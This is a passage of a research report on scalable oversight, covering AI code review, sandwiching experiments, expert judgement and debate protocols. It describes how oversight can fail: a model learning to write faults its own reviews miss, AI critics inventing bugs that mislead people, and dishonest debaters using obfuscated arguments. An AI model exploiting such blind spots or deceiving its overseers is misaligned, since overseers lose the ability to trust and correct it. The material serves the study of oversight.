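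Their own study examined pull requests that AI agents submitted to projects on GitHub. Where only review agents commented, maintainers merged 45.2% of 281 pull requests and closed 34.9% without merging. Where only people commented, maintainers merged 68.4% of 1,176 and closed 21.6% without merging. These figures don't show that AI review causes pull requests to be abandoned. A pull request may attract no human comments because no maintainer wants the change. A reviewer that finds serious faults also ought to reduce the merge rate.

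Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that useless comments were partly to blame. In 60.2% of the 98 abandoned pull requests with only AI comments, at most 30% of the comments raised a substantive problem. They identified such problems partly by searching for keywords, which can miss useful comments that are worded unusually. They also didn't calculate the same figure for merged pull requests, so their results don't show whether noisy reviews were more common among the abandoned ones.

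Benchmarks come closer to measuring accuracy. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) turned 234 human review comments into automated tests that fail on the original code and pass once the problem is fixed. They gave the same pull requests to an AI reviewer, had a coding agent revise the code according to its comments, and ran the tests. With Claude Code, Codex, Devin or PR-Agent as the reviewer, the revised code passed between 20% and 32% of the tests. Counting every test passed with at least one of the four reviewers, the total was 41.5%.

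A tool can notice a problem and still fail the test. In one case, a human reviewer wanted to remove a 200-character limit on a text field. Claude Code failed because it suggested raising the limit instead. The benchmark also gives no credit for finding real faults that the human reviewers missed. Two of the researchers read a sample of 92 AI comments and judged 84% useful. The tools mostly found different problems from the ones people had raised, so they are useful alongside human review but a poor replacement for it.

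More context doesn't always help a reviewer. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on 350 pull requests and found that they detected 15% to 31% of human-flagged issues when given only the diff. All eight did worse as Kumar added more of the surrounding code. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's result, possibly because OpenAI's reviewer chooses which files to open and can run the code to test a suspicion, whereas Kumar supplied fixed bundles of context. Both benchmarks date from March 2026, and newer models may well score higher.

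### Whether critique saves reviewers time

The best evidence on how AI affects review time comes from *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI to review code. Most thought it had made their reviews better (78%, against 4% who thought it had made them worse) and faster (68%, against 11% who thought it had made them slower).

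People who used AI for review didn't report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. None of four measures of AI use and exposure was associated with less difficulty, and having used AI for review at all was associated with slightly more (a correlation of 0.16). This is probably because people with too much to review turn to AI for help. One interviewee built a review agent because he could otherwise have spent eight hours a day on reviews. If the busiest people adopt the tools first, the tools could be saving them a good deal of time without the correlation showing it. Still, the result is evidence against the stronger claim that adopting AI review is enough to let people keep up.

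More basically, critique may not relieve the time limit, because each extra fault it points out gives the reviewer something more to check. Critique saves her time only if she reads less of the code herself, and whether that is wise depends on how many faults the tool misses.

Suppose a team receives 80 pull requests a week, four of them with a serious fault, and has half an hour to review each. Without AI, a half-hour review catches 60% of these faults, so 1.6 get through each week. Now suppose an AI reviewer catches half of the faults, independently of what people catch, and makes two comments per pull request that take five minutes each to check. The human reviewer has twenty minutes left to read the code, in which she catches half of the faults herself. Together they miss a quarter of the faults, so one gets through each week instead of 1.6, though the team spends as much time on review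 as before.

Suppose instead that she trusts the tool, checks its two comments and spends only five minutes on the code, catching 15% of the faults. This halves her reviewing time, but she and the tool together miss 42.5% of the faults. That lets 1.7 faults through each week, slightly more than before the team had the tool. These numbers are invented, and a better AI reviewer would make the second approach sensible. But the example shows that saving time and improving accuracy are separate benefits, and that a team that wants both needs to know how often the tool misses a fault.

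Many developers suspect they already rely on AI review too much. In the survey, 46% said they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI, and 28% said AI feedback was difficult or slow to verify at least half the time. Newman and colleagues found that developers suggested remedies for most of their problems with these tools, but none for over-reliance. At OpenAI, Trębacz had begun to see colleagues treat a clean review as proof that code was safe to deploy. She thought the problem was still small, judging by how often faults escaped.

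False comments can also do harm when people accept them. One interviewee described AI comments that looked reasonable but made no sense, which led developers to change working code and introduce problems. OpenAI had seen something similar with CriticGPT, whose invented bugs sometimes led trainers to label answers wrongly. Human evaluators are limited by their openness to persuasion, and adding a second AI gives them another source of plausible but false claims.

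A more promising use of these tools is to run them before a human reviewer sees the code. When developers in the survey picked the two most helpful organisational or workflow changes, they most often chose expecting authors to review their own code, with or without AI. If authors use the tools for this, they have to deal with the false alarms, but they should be able to do so faster than a colleague who is new to the change. This takes more of the authors' time and less of the reviewers', which is worthwhile if authors understand what they submit. But 49% of developers said that authors had become less able to explain their changes since AI-assisted coding began, while 26% said the opposite.

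Planting known faults would be a direct test here too, if reviewers had the same number of minutes with and without an AI reviewer.

### Faults that the writer and the reviewer both miss

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. If the model misunderstands how a payment library handles refunds, it may write faulty refund code and then approve it for the same reason. Trębacz and colleagues also watch for the model learning, without anyone intending it, to write faulty code that its own reviews don't catch.

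Running the reviewer several times doesn't solve this. Let s be the share of faults that every copy misses because all copies share the misunderstanding, and let m be the chance that one copy misses any other fault. Then k copies together miss

s + (1 − s)m^k.

If all copies of a reviewer miss the same 20% of faults, and each copy independently misses 20% of the rest, one copy misses 36% of the faults, two miss about 23%, and three miss about 21%. Adding more copies can't bring the figure below 20%. In the survey, developers rated multiple passes or multiple agents as the most helpful way to make AI review more precise, but some interviewees noticed that the extra agents often found the same issues.

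Using reviewers from different companies may help less than hoped. Together, the four tools that Zhang and colleagues tested passed 41.5% of the tests, but they would have passed about 69% if they had missed problems independently of one another. Some of the overlap in what they missed probably reflects tests that are hard for any reviewer to pass, so it doesn't prove that the models share misconceptions. The benchmark also doesn't compare a model's reviews of its own code with its reviews of another model's code.

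OpenAI's data can't settle the matter either, as the company partly acknowledges. The rate at which programmers act on comments doesn't measure faults that drew no comment. The recall test used faults that an earlier AI reviewer had found, so it would also leave out faults that successive models miss because of a shared misunderstanding. Trębacz and colleagues do report, without giving figures, that fewer merged pull requests later needed bug fixes. That is better evidence, because users and system failures can reveal faults that no reviewer noticed.

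To measure shared blind spots properly, researchers would need faults that people had found in code written by the reviewing model, so people would have to keep reading some AI-written code in full. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that staff now have little choice but to ask one copy of Astra, the company's latest flagship model, to read another's output. He added that people were still reading the code a model generation or so earlier.

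### Questions about purpose and design

Some questions in code review can't be answered from the code alone. The online shop's patch stopped double charges by dropping any second payment of the same amount within an hour, so customers who bought two gift cards at the same price got one free. A good AI critic could point out that two identical payments may be two real purchases. It could not decide whether the shop should ask such customers to confirm the second payment, accept an occasional double charge, or rewrite its payment system, because that depends on what the owners want and can afford.

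Human reviewers are spending more of their effort on questions like these. In the survey, 71% of developers agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 56% said they now put more effort into verifying that a pull request addresses the right problem. One reason is that AI tools handle small errors. Another is that AI-written code often includes features nobody asked for, so reviewers have to ask whether the author meant to add them.

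AI reviewers do worst on concerns of this kind. The tools in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues did relatively well on robustness and correctness, which a reviewer can often judge from a few lines of code. They did poorly on design and documentation, and they passed only 8% to 27% of the maintainability tests. Problems in these three weaker areas often depend on a project's unwritten conventions. Writing the conventions down could help, and 40% of the developers in the survey had tried this or seen it done.

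Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied reviews of instruction files, which many software projects now use to tell AI agents in ordinary prose how to behave. No test can show whether such an instruction is necessary or still true. The researchers collected 1,962 concerns that reviewers had raised about these files and ran three AI review tools on the same changes. The tools recovered only 1.3% to 3.9% of the concerns and rarely questioned whether an instruction was outdated or unnecessary.

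That is far below the scores on ordinary code, though the setup accounts for some of the gap. Yang and colleagues switched off web access so the tools couldn't look up the answers, which also made it harder to discover that an instruction named a software version that didn't exist. A reviewer built to report only serious bugs in code would also tend not to flag an unnecessary sentence. Even so, an instruction file affects everything an agent later does in the project, and teams that rely on AI to review it are getting very little checking.

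To answer most of these questions, a reviewer has to know the project's history and its users, or ask the people who set its goals. More reading time wouldn't be enough. As AI tools take over the search for small errors, the work left to people depends less on how much time they have and more on knowledge that only a few of them have.

### Whether this is scalable oversight in production

Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no frontier laboratory had been documented using scalable-oversight protocols in production. Nearly a year earlier, Trębacz had presented OpenAI's code reviewer as scalable oversight in practice and said it ran on all of the company's internal pull requests.

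The disagreement is partly about definitions. Under a broad definition of scalable oversight, which covers the cost of human review as well as its difficulty, OpenAI's reviewer qualifies because it helps people find faults in code that would cost too much to read in full. The statement by Bodkin and colleagues is too strong under that definition.

However, they were relying partly on the narrower definition from Bowman and colleagues, which concerns systems more capable than their supervisors. They may also have had in mind formal procedures such as debate, where researchers test whether a weaker judge reaches better verdicts. OpenAI hasn't published a test of that kind for its deployed reviewer. It has shown that programmers like the comments and often act on them, but not that their decisions to merge have become more reliable. In 2024 OpenAI said it was starting to build critics like CriticGPT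 into the process people use to rate ChatGPT's answers. That would be a clearer case, but OpenAI was announcing a plan rather than documenting a working system.

The two accounts also differ over what should scale. Bodkin and colleagues want people to keep understanding what their organisation builds, but people can steadily lose that understanding even when a tool reviews every pull request. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated review spread as human review shrank. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's own reporting that only 0.001% to 0.01% of its coding agents' internal sessions were escalated for review. An AI reviewer extends human oversight when a person uses its comments to reach a better decision. If nobody reads the code or the comments, the AI reviewer is making the decision, so someone has to oversee it.

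## Expertise as the limit in science, and protocols that stretch expert judgement

The engineer who could review the payment patch in an afternoon would make little progress on the enzyme claim even in a week, because she wouldn't know which facts to look for. Expertise is also harder to add than reviewing time. A company can hire another reviewer within months, but only a handful of people may be able to judge an answer to a new research question, and training one more takes years.

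### What half an hour of searching achieves

The best-known measurement of this gap comes from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues released in 2023. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search wouldn't give away the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% without the questions that the experts later recognised as flawed. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, despite having unrestricted web access and spending more than 30 minutes per question on average.

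Each question has four options, so pure guessing scores 25%. Someone who knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 34% then corresponds to knowing 12% of the answers, and 65% to knowing 53%. Half an hour of unrestricted searching helped the non-specialists very little. A month of study might have helped, but few evaluators will have that long for each question.

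GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, a little above the non-specialists. According to *Sanity Checks*, later models have done much better, mostly on a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. Diamond contains only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This selection makes experts look nearly perfect, so the models' scores on Diamond are hard to compare with the experts' 65%.

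### Sandwiching

A model that knows more than most people but less than specialists is useful for experiments. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed "sandwiching" such a model between a group of people less capable than it at some task and a group more capable. Researchers then look for ways to help the less capable group reach the judgements of the more capable one. For example, people without medical training might try to get good medical advice from a model, and doctors would then mark the result. The doctors must not help or supply any data before then, because people who oversee a model that surpasses every doctor will have nobody to ask.

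One reader of Cotra's proposal pointed out that businesses have faced this problem for centuries. When an owner needs a contract, she doesn't know the law and her lawyer doesn't know what she wants. The reader expected that an owner who was also a lawyer would get a much better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together, and knew of no good solution. If the reader is right, AI help won't easily close the gap either, though a sandwiching experiment would at least measure how much of it remains.

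Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment, using exam questions and short stories. The assisted participants were still less accurate than experts.

| | Exam questions | Short stories, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
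| Published estimate for experts or unhurried readers | 90% | 94% |

No experts took part, because both tasks came with an answer key. The 90% is only a guess at what a committee of specialists would score. The assisted participants were also overconfident. On the 84 exam questions where their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, they were right 81% of the time. Unlike real overseers, they saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked.

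### Where the improvement came from

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts and proposed that people may have answered the exam questions themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. This is less encouraging than the participants' own view that they had done well by cross-examining the model. Participants were most accurate when they hadn't talked to the model at all, and each further message was associated with slightly lower odds of a correct answer. The same pattern turned up in a replication with a stronger model. The pattern doesn't prove the paper's explanation, since people probably talked longest about the hardest questions.

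Some arithmetic makes the explanation more plausible. A person who scores 57.2% alone on four-option questions knows about 43% of the answers, if she guesses the rest. Asked directly, without any special prompting, the model also scored 57.2%. If she answers the 43% herself and takes the model's answer for the other 57%, and the model does equally well on both groups of questions, she scores

0.429 + 0.571 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756.

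The participants scored 75.4%. The match is partly luck, because in reality a question that stumps a person is more likely to stump the model too, which would lower the calculated score, and the model did better with more careful prompting, which would raise it. But the calculation shows that a gain of this size is possible without anyone detecting any of the model's mistakes.

The gain also depends on people knowing things that the model doesn't. In a longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia and colleagues conclude that this advantage shrinks as models improve. Once a model knows everything its overseer knows, she adds nothing by answering the familiar questions herself.

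This strategy was useless on the short stories, because nobody knew them in advance, and the length of the conversations had no significant relationship with accuracy. Yet the combined vote improved more on the stories than on the exam questions. Participants told Bowman and colleagues that they had asked the model to quote the passage containing the answer, or had searched the story for names the model mentioned. Someone short of time can check a quotation in seconds, but someone who doesn't know any chemistry has no equivalent of the story to search. The chat window therefore probably helped with the time limit and the lack of expertise for different reasons, and the help with the time limit looks more likely to last.

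### Two experiments with harder questions

Recchia and colleagues wanted to see what happens when people can't rely on their own knowledge, so they wrote or adapted two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language with few speakers.

In the preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model's first answer was right on exactly three of the four. Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after the conversation, which was significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's first answer every time.

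Half of the participants had first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, which amounts to a single round of debate. This group scored 73% and the other group 69%, too small a difference to show that the arguments helped overall. But on the questions that the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. They had moved less towards the model's answer in general, which helps when the model is wrong but lowers accuracy when it is right.

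Questioning the model did sometimes work. The researchers read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer even though the model's first answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model simply gave the correct answer this time. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both.

The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one, they stated how confident they were, read an answer from GPT-4 that they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received six questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

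People with this guidance got 73% right and people without it got 74%, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone got 75%, so twenty minutes of research per question left people about as accurate as if they had accepted all of its answers. Research also made them more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Many took finding no contradiction as confirmation, including one participant who concluded that the model had to be right because they found nothing that disputed it.

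A specialist would have known where to look for the contradiction. Experts who examined the guidance for the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, and the participants couldn't tell which ones those were.

The experiment is good evidence that extra time can fail to make up for a lack of expertise, and can even strengthen a wrong belief. It is weak evidence about scalable oversight as a whole, because the help was simple, the judges were lay people, and both models are now old. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the results reveal little about stronger methods, such as debate over several rounds.

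### When experts are no longer a reliable reference

Sandwiching also needs experts who know more than the model, and they are becoming harder to find. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long solutions to difficult questions, some correct and some with errors that experts had identified. Models then had to say what was wrong with each flawed solution. This is harder than judging whether a solution is flawed, which a model can get right for the wrong reason.

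| Domain | Best model | Comparison | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 80.4% | 34.4% | One clinician |
| Surgery | 81.9% | 84.6% | Majority vote of three clinicians |
| Contract and evidence law | 81.9% | 58.7% | Human experts, small dataset |
| Lojban | 86.6% | 86.7% | One expert |
| Arguments about Python code | 76.8% | 59.6% | Human experts |
| Arguments about Python code, right verdict but wrong reasons | 40.1% | 26.4% | Human experts |
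| Science questions from GPQA Diamond | 69.1% | 78.5% | OpenAI's o3, given the correct solution |
| Mathematics | 87.4% | 90.5% | OpenAI's o3, given the correct solution |

The rows for science and mathematics contain no human score. For these rows, the researchers showed o3 the correct solution next to the flawed one and asked it to describe the first error. The comparison shows that models miss errors they could find when given the correct solution, but not whether they have overtaken scientists.

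The lone clinician's 34% probably understates what doctors can do. Several clinicians had produced the answer key, so a clinician working alone lost marks whenever another AI model judged that her description of a problem didn't match theirs. In surgery, where three clinicians voted, they did about as well as the best model. The coding results don't fit the matching argument very well. Reviewers in coding are supposed to lack only time, but experts matched the accepted explanation of a faulty argument about code in only 60% of cases.

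*FindTheFlaws* (2025), the first version of the work, reported that experts still beat the best models on some of the tasks and recommended those tasks for oversight experiments. The 2026 version tested newer models, and the best of them reached or passed its conservative estimates of expert performance on most of the datasets.

This is a problem for sandwiching because the experiment scores a method by how often it agrees with the experts. Suppose experts answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. One oversight method leads non-experts to copy the experts' answers, mistakes included. It agrees with them 100% of the time and is right 80% of the time. Another method is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the experts'. It agrees with them when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in

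0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

of cases. The experiment would rank the better method well below the worse one.

Cotra anticipated this problem. She expected that methods which had worked across several domains while experts could still check them would have a good chance of continuing to work afterwards, provided that no expert knowledge had leaked into them. That is reasonable, but nobody could confirm it where experts can no longer check the results. Researchers can instead weaken the judge, by using a smaller AI model or withholding information, so that they always have a better-informed reference. The short stories suggest some caution about withholding information, because a judge who can check a quotation is in a different position from one who doesn't understand it.

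### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Another approach requires less of each expert. Specialists can often reject an answer in their own field without knowing the right one. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease but not know what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such rejections.

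Suppose each question has K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For each question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the answer in her field is correct. If she says yes, they know the correct answer, and if she says no, they know only that this one is wrong.

On the questions where she said no, A is the system's accuracy and q is the share for which it chose the answer she had ruled out.

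1. When the system is right, it never chooses the ruled-out answer.
2. When it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong answers. Because the researchers picked the specialist at random, each wrong answer was equally likely to be the one ruled out, so the two coincide with probability 1/(K − 1).
3. Therefore q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), which gives A = 1 − (K − 1)q.

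With four options and a system that picks the ruled-out answer 10% of the time, the system's estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10 = 70%. Yin and colleagues instead use how often the system avoids the ruled-out answer, which is 90% here. Their formula, (K − 1) × 0.90 − (K − 2), where K is the number of options, also gives 70%.

Rejections carry less information than full answers, so researchers need 1 + (K − 2)/A rejections to match the precision of one full answer, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. With four options and 70% accuracy, that is about 3.9. In practice, some specialists will say yes, which gives a full answer. Out of 400 questions, about 100 would produce a full answer and 300 a rejection. The best combination of the two has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 if all 400 questions had full answers.

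The estimate relies on every wrong answer being equally likely to be ruled out. Choosing the specialist at random guarantees this as long as she must answer yes or no. If she may decline to answer, she will tend to rule out the obviously wrong answers and decline to judge the tempting ones, which an AI system is most likely to choose. Suppose the system is right 70% of the time, and its wrong choices match the ruled-out answer one time in five instead of one in three. Then q falls from 10% to 6%, and the estimate rises from the correct 70% to 82%.

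The specialists also have to be right. With four options, an error of one percentage point in q shifts the estimate by three points. A specialist who wrongly rejects the correct answer makes the system look worse if the system chose that answer.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on finance and medical benchmarks. They also used the estimate to guide an automated search for better AI agents, which improved the agents' performance. Multiple-choice questions suit the method because someone has already listed the possible answers and included the right one. A biologist assessing a new explanation of an enzyme has no such list. The method also measures how often a system is right across many questions, so she can't use it to decide whether to believe this particular explanation. It would be more useful for choosing which system to consult.

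### How experts judged AI-written research

Open-ended research is harder to evaluate because the evaluator has to judge the choice of experiments and the conclusions as well as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed what the agents had written. They were the people best placed to judge it, having spent months on the same questions.

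The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and had started from hypotheses much like the authors' own. But they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent tried a few signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. The reviewer of that paper called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The other reviewer found the choice of experiments "bizarre". Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, produced nearly all the same failures.

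The agents had their drafts reviewed by another copy of the model, which never recommended acceptance. Its final reviews contained many of the human experts' main criticisms, but placed them among minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally good, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. The rejections therefore don't show that AI reviewers can replace the experts. One of the outside AI review tools did recommend accepting early drafts.

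The human verdicts also have weaknesses. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Two papers are a small sample, and the researchers plan to test newer models with a larger one. The verdicts are still credible because the papers had plain faults, including exceeding the conference's page limit. It is unknown how well experts would judge an AI-written paper that was good or had less obvious faults.

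Ordinary peer review gives some reason for concern. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Kirgis and colleagues blame this partly on reviewers who aren't experts in the paper's subject. Their own reviewers clearly were experts, but time was again the limit, because such a review takes days and the study could therefore cover only two papers.

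### Formal proof

In mathematics, software can take over part of the expert's work. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. A mathematician who trusts the program doesn't have to follow the argument, however long or strange, even if the AI that wrote it was careless or dishonest.

An evaluator who uses a program to check a formal proof still has to read what the proof claims to establish. Suppose an AI announces that it has proved that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous open problem. If its definition of "prime" accidentally includes every odd number, the program will correctly accept a proof of a few lines, because every even number above 2 is obviously the sum of two odd numbers. Checking the definitions takes expertise, though usually far less than checking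 the proof. This makes formal proof an unusually effective way to stretch expert judgement, but only for results that someone has translated into the program's language, since a proof in ordinary prose still needs a reader who understands it.

Most of science can't be translated this way. A proof assistant can verify a calculation about an enzyme, but not that the enzyme behaves as the calculation assumes. It also couldn't have caught the errors in the two AI-written papers, where the agents chose unsuitable data and drew conclusions that their experiments didn't support.

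## Debate as a way for weaker judges to evaluate scientific claims

When a scientific claim has no formal proof, somebody has to weigh the arguments for it, and non-specialists often don't know where to look for mistakes. In a debate, a second AI system looks for them, and the judge has to settle only the point on which the two systems still disagree.

### How a debate narrows to one point

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the protocol as a game.

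1. Two AI systems, conventionally called Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and decides which of them said the most useful true things.
5. One wins and the other loses, and training rewards winning.

Suppose the claim is that the mutation disables the enzyme by changing its shape, and the judge is the engineer, who knows no biochemistry. Alice says the claim is right, while Bob says the mutated enzyme keeps its shape but cells make too little of it. Alice then cites an experiment in which biologists compared equal amounts of the normal and the mutated enzyme, and only the normal one worked. Bob objects that the amounts weren't equal, because much of the mutated enzyme had clumped together and the measurement counted the clumps. Alice quotes a sentence from the paper's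 methods section in which the biologists report removing any clumps before measuring. The engineer still can't assess the enzyme's shape, but she can check whether the sentence is in the paper. If Bob has no reply that he expects to change the engineer's mind, he gives up and Alice wins.

The debate is short because it follows a single line of argument. Alice can't drop the experiment halfway and bring up a different one, since a debater who switches arguments loses. Bob needs to refute only one of her points.

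Irving and colleagues used a question about prime numbers to show how far this narrowing can go. Alice says there are 78,498 primes below a million, too many for a judge to count. The judge instead asks her how many lie in each half of the range and checks that the two counts add up to her total. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and the process repeats. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A calculation with a trillion steps would need only about 40 rounds.

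In complexity theory terms, a judge limited to computations of manageable length could use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who sees one system's answer and supporting evidence, without an opponent, can settle only problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

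With human judges, the method depends on Irving and colleagues' stated assumption that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". They had some informal support for it. When people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, the liar had to invent a new lie to explain each detail, and the honest player usually won. But a photograph is easy to understand once someone reveals the right part. In a long technical proof, the last disputed step may contain words that the judge has never seen. Irving and colleagues suggest that she could still check the logic, but admit that this will probably leave readers uneasy.

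### What the theory guarantees

Under the 2018 theory, the honest debater might have to carry out an exponentially long calculation to find the lie. The theory also covered only deterministic procedures, which always give the same result for the same input. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed both limitations. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only a manageable number of steps, even against a liar who can take exponentially many.

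Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) restate one of these protocols in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In it, Alice claims that a long procedure, which may consult human judgement, would answer "yes" with probability at least two thirds. The paper describes the protocol as follows.

1. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next entry in the record is a 1 rather than a 0.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number, and the combination decides the entry.
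3. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks that the probability Alice stated is wrong.
4. If he does, the judge repeats that one step many times and compares the results with her figure.
5. If he never stops it, the last entry is the verdict.

The shared random number closes a gap in the original theory. If Alice could choose the chance events herself, she could make each one look plausible and still reach a very improbable conclusion.

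The guarantee also requires that the procedure's answer not be too sensitive to the human judgements it uses. If the probabilities of those judgements shift by at most δ, the probability of a "yes" must shift by at most Kδ, where K is a fixed number. The judge has to repeat the disputed step 192d² log 100 times, where d is 150K rounded up. Even with K = 1, that is about 20 million human judgements. Proofs of this kind often use constants far larger than practice would need. The number of repetitions doesn't grow with the length of the procedure, which is what matters for the theory.

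### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob can use these protocols only if he can find the faulty step. Suppose Alice supports her claim about the enzyme with a hundred-step calculation that contains one error, and neither of them can tell where it is. Bob may have good reason to doubt the conclusion, perhaps because it contradicts a well-known experiment. The rules still require him to pick a step, and if he picks at random, he has a 1% chance of finding the error. Researchers working on debate described this in December 2020 as the *obfuscated-arguments problem*. It is serious because Alice can produce such an argument without knowing where the error is, while finding it may take Bob an impossible amount of work.

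Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed an answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability and no longer has to call any of them false. Alice must then choose a smaller claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and argue about it.

In the hundred-step example, Bob could say that each step is 99% likely to be right. If the steps fail independently, the chance that all are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so Alice hasn't established her conclusion. To do better, she has to show that he misjudged a particular step, and she can't do that reliably if she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

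The same arithmetic shows why the protocol needs a *stability* condition. If all hundred steps are correct, each of Bob's estimates is off by only one percentage point, yet he arrives at 37%. An honest prover can count on winning only if she has an argument whose conclusion barely changes when the estimates are slightly off. A long chain in which every step must be correct does not meet this condition, but a conclusion that needs only 60 of 100 independent measurements to agree would. Many scientific conclusions have this kind of support, though it is seldom as independent as in this example.

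### When the debaters hold text that the judge can't see

Testing debate requires debaters with an advantage over the judge. In 2018, AI systems rarely had an advantage in reasoning, so Irving and colleagues gave their debaters more information instead. The debaters saw a whole image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them, and the dishonest one had to commit to a wrong answer in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. Without that commitment, it won 74.4% of the time, because the dishonest debater could change its answer during the debate.

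Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave the idea a more realistic test in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two language models debated questions about a story that they could read and quote but the judge couldn't see. A program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges reached 88% accuracy and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, as one would expect if truth is easier to defend than falsehood.

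Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three sets of experiments in which judges did worse with a consultant than with a debate. Human judges in consultancies made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Recchia and colleagues describe an earlier result in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and so became less accurate. But consultancy is partly a weak comparison by design, since the consultant has to defend its answer even when it could give a better one.

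These experiments are useful, but they only test judges who lack a text. A judge who can't see the story may get everything she needs from one genuine quotation. Someone evaluating a claim about an enzyme may have all the relevant papers and still not understand them, so the debaters would have to help her by reasoning better than she does.

Debate has produced smaller gains when the judge sees the same information as the debaters. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debates between strong models, with weaker models as judges, on mathematics, coding, logic and texts that only the debaters could read. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

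Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions under which debate does help. One model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, another said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged the solution. Neither of the first two models had to defend a position it thought was false. The judges' scores gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In three of five combinations of models, debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points over hearing only from the model that wrote the solution, and in the other two it made no difference.

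Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of repeating them. In the two combinations where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic joined. Because they had only five combinations, Elasky and colleagues present this rule as a hypothesis.

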